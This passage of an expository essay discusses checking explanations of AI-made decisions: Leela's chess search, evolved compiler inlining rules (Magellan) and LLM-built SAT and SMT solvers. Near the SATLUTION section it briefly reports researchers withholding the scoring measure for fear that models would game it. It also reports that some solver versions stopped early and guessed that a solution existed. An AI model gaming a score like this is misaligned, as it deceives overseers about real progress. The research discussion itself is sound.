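With a limit of one position, the engine plays the network's first choice. By 128 positions, it has corrected most of the failures. The explanation that Leela rejects a sacrifice because its late layers favour safe play may therefore be true of the network but wrong about the engine's move. The preference for safety does slow the engine's search for the solution. When Sandmann and colleagues took the move probabilities from the second-to-last layer instead of the last, the engine found 75.3 percent of the solutions within 8 positions, up from 53.7 percent.

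Some researchers explain the search instead of the network. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, call this field Explainable Search and propose that common extensions of tree search can supply extra data for explanations. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, have a language model answer users' questions from the recorded tree. Their system checks whether the tree contains enough evidence to answer, extends the search if not, and then cites figures such as visit counts and estimated values.

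An auditor can check a language model's explanation of a move against the search record. If the model writes that the engine rejected a move after 400 visits because the move's value fell, the auditor can easily check both the visit count and the fall. In an engine like Leela, however, the values come from a neural network, so a full explanation would also have to identify the evaluations that led the search to favour one move, then test what caused them inside the network. A search of 2,048 positions may involve hundreds of such evaluations.

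### What an audit would require

Recovered explanations can identify part of what drove a decision. Researchers changed Leela's feature for the g2 pawn and its link between the squares of future moves, and found that each had a large effect on the engine's output. An auditor who wants to know why the engine made a particular move also needs to know how much of the decision the explanation covers.

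One way to find out is *forward simulation*, a test Jacovi and Goldberg describe in which people see an input and an explanation and try to predict the system's decision. Chess players could try to predict Leela's moves in positions they had not seen before, with one group given explanations and a second group given only the positions. The explanations would have to leave out the chosen move. The test would also need to include forgotten puzzles, because strong players could often guess Leela's move in ordinary positions just by looking for a good one.

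Good predictions alone would not prove that an explanation is faithful, since a rule fitted from outside might predict the moves just as well. The auditor also needs controlled interventions on positions not used to find the explanation. The size of the effects matters too, because a proposed cause that changes a probability by 4 points can't be the main explanation for an observed difference of 62 points.

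Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation method will be faithful in every case, and propose measuring faithfulness for particular tasks and kinds of input. For Leela, a claim might cover one version of the network, on hard tactical puzzles, with a search limit of 128 positions. Outsiders could test such a claim because Leela's weights are public. Sandmann and colleagues have also released their code, and estimate that others could reproduce their main experiments in two to three days on a workstation like theirs.

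## What happens when search writes readable rules

Researchers who want reasons from a trained network have to recover them afterwards and then show that those reasons produced the decision. They can skip both steps if they search for a readable program and use it to make the decisions. If the program also outperforms the alternatives, the second premise, that stronger systems give no checkable reasons, is false for that task.

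### Searching through programs

In program search, a language model writes a piece of code and a scorer runs it to measure how well it does. The model then receives some of the best code so far and writes variations on it, and the cycle repeats. Suppose the task is to pack items into as few boxes as possible. Each box holds 10 kilograms, and items of 4, 7, 3 and 6 kilograms arrive in that order. The model's first rule puts each item in the first box with room, so the 4 and the 3 share a box, the 7 has its own, and the 6 needs a third. A variation puts each item in the fullest box with room. The 3 then joins the 7 and the 6 joins the 4, so the search keeps this second rule because it needs only two boxes.

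Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this method in 2023 on packing problems and on a question in combinatorics. AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. According to *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch improved single functions. The language model that proposes the code is as opaque as any other large network, but the finished program runs without it.

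### A compiler rule in 143 lines

Google's neural inliner decides whether a compiler should copy a function into the code that calls it. In January 2026, Chen and colleagues described a readable alternative, Magellan, which uses AlphaEvolve to write the decision rule in C++. The search started from a rule that never inlined a function. For each candidate, Magellan rebuilt the compiler, compiled a Google search application and measured the finished program. As with the neural network in *MLGO*, the compiler separately checks whether inlining is legal.

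In one run, the model could combine only 38 measurements that engineers had prepared for neural networks. After a day and a half, the best rule made the application 4.27 percent smaller than LLVM's handcrafted rule did. In another run, the model could use any information that LLVM makes available about a call, and the reduction reached 5.23 percent. The new rule has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for the handcrafted one. It makes its decision in this order:

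1. Obey the programmer's explicit instructions, and refuse if the function's body is unavailable.
2. Inline any function with fewer than 10 instructions.
3. Inline a function of up to 150 instructions if the program uses it only once, because the original copy may then disappear. Also inline fairly short functions that never write to memory.
4. Otherwise, compare a weighted count of the function's instructions with a threshold, and inline if the count is lower.

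In the weighted count, a call or branch counts as 3, a memory access or division as 2, and most other instructions as 1. The threshold starts at 25 and falls to 5 if the programmer wants the function kept small. Each argument adds 7 if its type matches exactly, and another 10 if it is a constant, since constants often let the compiler simplify the copy.

For example, a function that several callers use, that writes to memory and that should stay small might have 12 simple instructions, 4 memory accesses and 4 calls or branches. Its count is then 12 + (4 × 2) + (4 × 3) = 32. If a call passes one constant and one variable, the threshold is 5 + 17 + 7 = 29, and the compiler does not inline the call. If both arguments are constants, the threshold is 5 + 17 + 17 = 39, and the compiler inlines it. An engineer can do this sum on paper to find out why one call grew the program and another didn't,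 but can't do the same with the neural inliner.

The readable rule also matched or slightly beat the neural network in each of four monthly comparisons that Chen and colleagues ran on the search application. Across more than ten production programs, the best evolved rule reduced size by 8.79 percent on average, against 8.52 percent for the network. The network was about two years old, so a newly trained one might have done better. But the comparison shows that Google could have used a readable rule for this task without losing any of the network's savings.

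Speed was much harder to improve, partly because Magellan has to run each compiled program as well as build it. Chen and colleagues used the compiler Clang as the test program and again started from a rule that always returned "no". With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best rule the search found left Clang 2.4 percent slower than LLVM's own rule did. The newer Gemini 3 Pro got no further than matching LLVM's rule in about a week. It beat that rule, by 0.61 percent, only when the researchers started it from the best rule the older model had found. The gain is small and was measured on one program, but LLVM's rule was already very well tuned.

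Chen and colleagues warn against assuming that short code is maintainable. LLVM's handcrafted rule handles both speed and program size, while the 143-line rule handles only size. A rule that handled both might be longer.

Engineers can still learn something about a long rule from the short one that replaces it. Magellan also searched for a rule to decide which values the compiler should consider first when it assigns them to the processor's registers. The resulting rule gives every value the same priority. It came within 0.15 percent of LLVM's intricate handcrafted priorities on a large search workload, which suggests that those priorities hardly mattered for that workload.

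### What a reader can find in the code

Anyone who reads the 143 lines can find a part that has almost no effect. In the last step, the rule adds 80 to the threshold if the program uses the function only once. But the third step has already accepted every such function with up to 150 instructions, so the bonus can affect only functions with at least 151, and their weighted count is even higher. In code that should stay small, the bonus raises the threshold from 5 to 85, before any allowance for arguments. It could change a decision only for a call with an unusual number of arguments.

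The speed rule repays reading even more. Here the language model wrote the logic and left ten numbers open, and a separate program tuned them by trying different values. Some of the results are odd:

| Number in the speed rule | Tuned value | Permitted range | What the code does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting threshold | 200 | 10 to 200 | Sets the cost below which the compiler inlines, before adjustments |
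| Multiplier for "hot" calls | 10 | 1 to 10 | Multiplies the threshold for calls that run often |
| Bonus for a constant argument | 68 | 0 to 100 | Raises the threshold |
| Size of a "large" caller | 9,207 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Lowers the threshold by 21 percent above this size |
| Penalty for recursion | 22 | 0 to 100 | Nothing |

The recursion penalty is meant to discourage the compiler from copying a function into itself. The surrounding code rejects all such calls before it runs the rule, so the penalty never applies. The tuning program still assigned it a value of 22, which looks as carefully chosen as the other values.

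The starting threshold and the multiplier both ended at the top of their permitted ranges, so better values may lie beyond them. Together they set a threshold of 2,000 for a hot call, in a rule that counts most instructions as 1. The code treats a call as hot if it runs more than one eighth as often as the function that contains it, so even an unconditional call in a function that runs once, when the program starts, is hot. The rule therefore favours almost any call that isn't rare within its own function, although the name "hot" suggests that it favours the busiest parts of the program.

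Nobody could have made these discoveries about a neural network in an afternoon's reading. But they only show what the rule does, not why the multiplier should be 10. The numbers are there because programs that contained them scored well, as with the weights in Stockfish's old evaluation. A good score for the whole rule does not justify every number in it. The recursion penalty, for example, never affected the score, so the score is not evidence for its value.

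### Solvers too large to read

Yu and colleagues applied program search to whole SAT solvers, which have tens of thousands of lines of code across hundreds of files. Their system, SATLUTION, began with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of 70 cycles, one language model planned changes, another edited the code, and 800 computers tested the result on that year's 400 problems. On the 2025 problems, which the search had never used, SATLUTION's best solver solved 347. The 2025 competition winner solved 334 on the same hardware (its official total, on other machines, was 327).

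Yu and colleagues describe this as a victory over human-designed winners. However, *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) points out that the makers of the 2025 winner had also used language models to optimise it. The result is therefore better evidence of what extensive program search can add than of whether machines outperform people.

SATLUTION's solvers were kept correct mainly by testing, not by reading their code. Each new version first had to compile and handle 115 easy formulas. It then had to solve harder ones, and other programs checked its assignments and DRAT proofs. Over the 70 cycles, 11 versions crashed on some problems, 4 failed the correctness checks and 9 became much slower. The system discarded them all. In an earlier trial of 20 cycles without the team's written rules for the models, 7 versions failed and 8 were much slower. Some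 of the changes made a solver stop early and guess that a solution existed.

People wrote the checks and stepped in when the models could not repair a crash or a wrong answer. In later cycles they also suggested the broader strategies. Yu and colleagues withheld the competition's own measure, which combines speed with the number of problems solved, until after cycle 33 because they feared the models would find tricks to improve the score without improving the solver.

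Each line of such a solver is ordinary C or C++, but the changes added more than 10,000 lines, and Yu and colleagues found them too interdependent to test one at a time. Whether a person or a program wrote it, a solver this large falls outside Michie's human window, as Ross Quinlan's decision tree does.

That need not matter for correctness. Green and colleagues had a coding agent write new solvers for 189 families of SAT problems, at an average cost of $37 each. Including checking time, the best solver for each family was on average about five times as fast as the strongest of four competition winners. Nobody read all the code, but the researchers used language models to survey nearly 500,000 lines of it and relied on certificates to check the answers.

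They also ran each family's best solver on the other families' problems. The checking tools rejected answers in seven combinations of solver and family. Six were false alarms, caused by a bug in an unverified program that prepares proofs for checking. The seventh was a real error. The solver read its input in 64-kilobyte blocks and lost a minus sign if a block ended between the sign and its variable. A careful reader could easily miss that bug, but checking the certificate exposed it even though nobody was looking for it.

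Some of these small solvers contain a reason that a general solver would never produce. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and reports that no solution exists because there are more rooks than rows. Like the colour argument about dominoes, this explains why the problem has no solution.

Solvers optimised by language models may also overfit their benchmarks, as *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) warns. SATLUTION's results on the next year's problems are evidence against severe overfitting, and Green and colleagues found that, with some exceptions, their solvers did about as well on withheld problems as on the ones the agent had seen. A solver for one family of colouring problems scored 10,000 times worse than the competition winners because the withheld set included a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, a kind the agent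 had never seen in that family.

### The 2026 competition and a solver nobody wrote

Each track of the 2026 SAT Competition had sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, with their own awards instead of the regular prizes.

机器之心's *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026) reports that a team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the "SAT group" of the parallel AI track, presumably the part for formulas that have solutions. Green and colleagues combined more than a hundred early versions of their specialised solvers into a general solver, and they say it won "the SAT track". Both they and SAtRes name a different solver as the overall winner of the main track, so "the SAT track" can't mean the whole main track.

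Certificates are harder to produce in the related field of SMT solving. In *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026), a coding agent built a solver for formulas about equality between unknown functions. The agent wrote all the new code, building on the existing SAT solver CaDiCaL, and the researchers inspected that code only minimally. The solver handled 7,468 benchmark problems, nearly as many as the established solvers z3 (7,500) and cvc5 (7,494).

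When this solver reports a solution, another solver can check it. For "no solution" answers, the agent had to produce a proof in Lean, which Janota and Olšák found the hardest part of the project. Lean accepted 285 of about 4,200 attempts. Most of the others ran out of time or contained steps that Lean's automatic tools could not complete. Lean found no false proofs, but for most "no solution" answers, users have only the solver's test record and its agreement with other solvers to rely on. They could read the source code, but small slips are easy to miss. Early versions ignored "and" and "or", and a later one failed to simplify t = t to "true".

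### Explanations from the model that wrote the code

Language models can also explain their code in words. For each version, SATLUTION required one file setting out the planned changes and why they should help, another listing the actual changes, and a third recording the results. Over the project, the models wrote 27,593 lines of such documents and other notes, more than twice the 12,774 lines of changes to the solvers.

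A prediction written before the test is useful because the test can refute it. But if a version with several changes solves more problems, the result doesn't show which change was responsible or whether the written reason was right. For example, the model might predict that a new way of shortening clauses will save time, but the savings might come from a better memory layout in the same version.

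Explanations of bug fixes are easier to test. Janota and Olšák reproduce a note in which the agent explains that it added a clause because the solver had been treating "true" and "false" as equal and therefore reporting "no solution" for formulas that had one. Anyone can remove the clause, run one of those formulas and see whether the wrong answer returns. Claims about a feature's effect on performance can be tested the same way if the feature can be switched off on its own. Solvers of this type often work out early which equalities follow from the ones they already have. With that feature switched off, the agent's solver handled 7,478 problems, ten more than with it on, so the usual argument for the feature did not hold on these benchmarks.

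The comments in Magellan's size rule are less reliable guides. According to one, the bonus of 80 "Significantly increases threshold". This is true, but a reader would not guess from it that the bonus hardly ever changes a decision. Several others label part of the logic a "Crazy Idea", which may be honest, but none of the comments reports a test of the idea on its own.

Neither Yu and colleagues nor Janota and Olšák tested whether the written reasons describe what led the model to propose a change. An auditor of the finished program seldom needs to know this, because the code determines what the compiler or solver does, and deleting a line shows what it contributes.

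That test requires access to the code and a suitable benchmark. Chen and colleagues printed their inlining rules in full, but they scored the size rule on a Google application that outsiders can't compile, so outsiders would have to repeat the test on other programs. SATLUTION is closed-source, so Green and colleagues left it out of their comparisons. SATLUTION's developers can read every line of the solver, while outsiders have the published results and a description of how the search worked.
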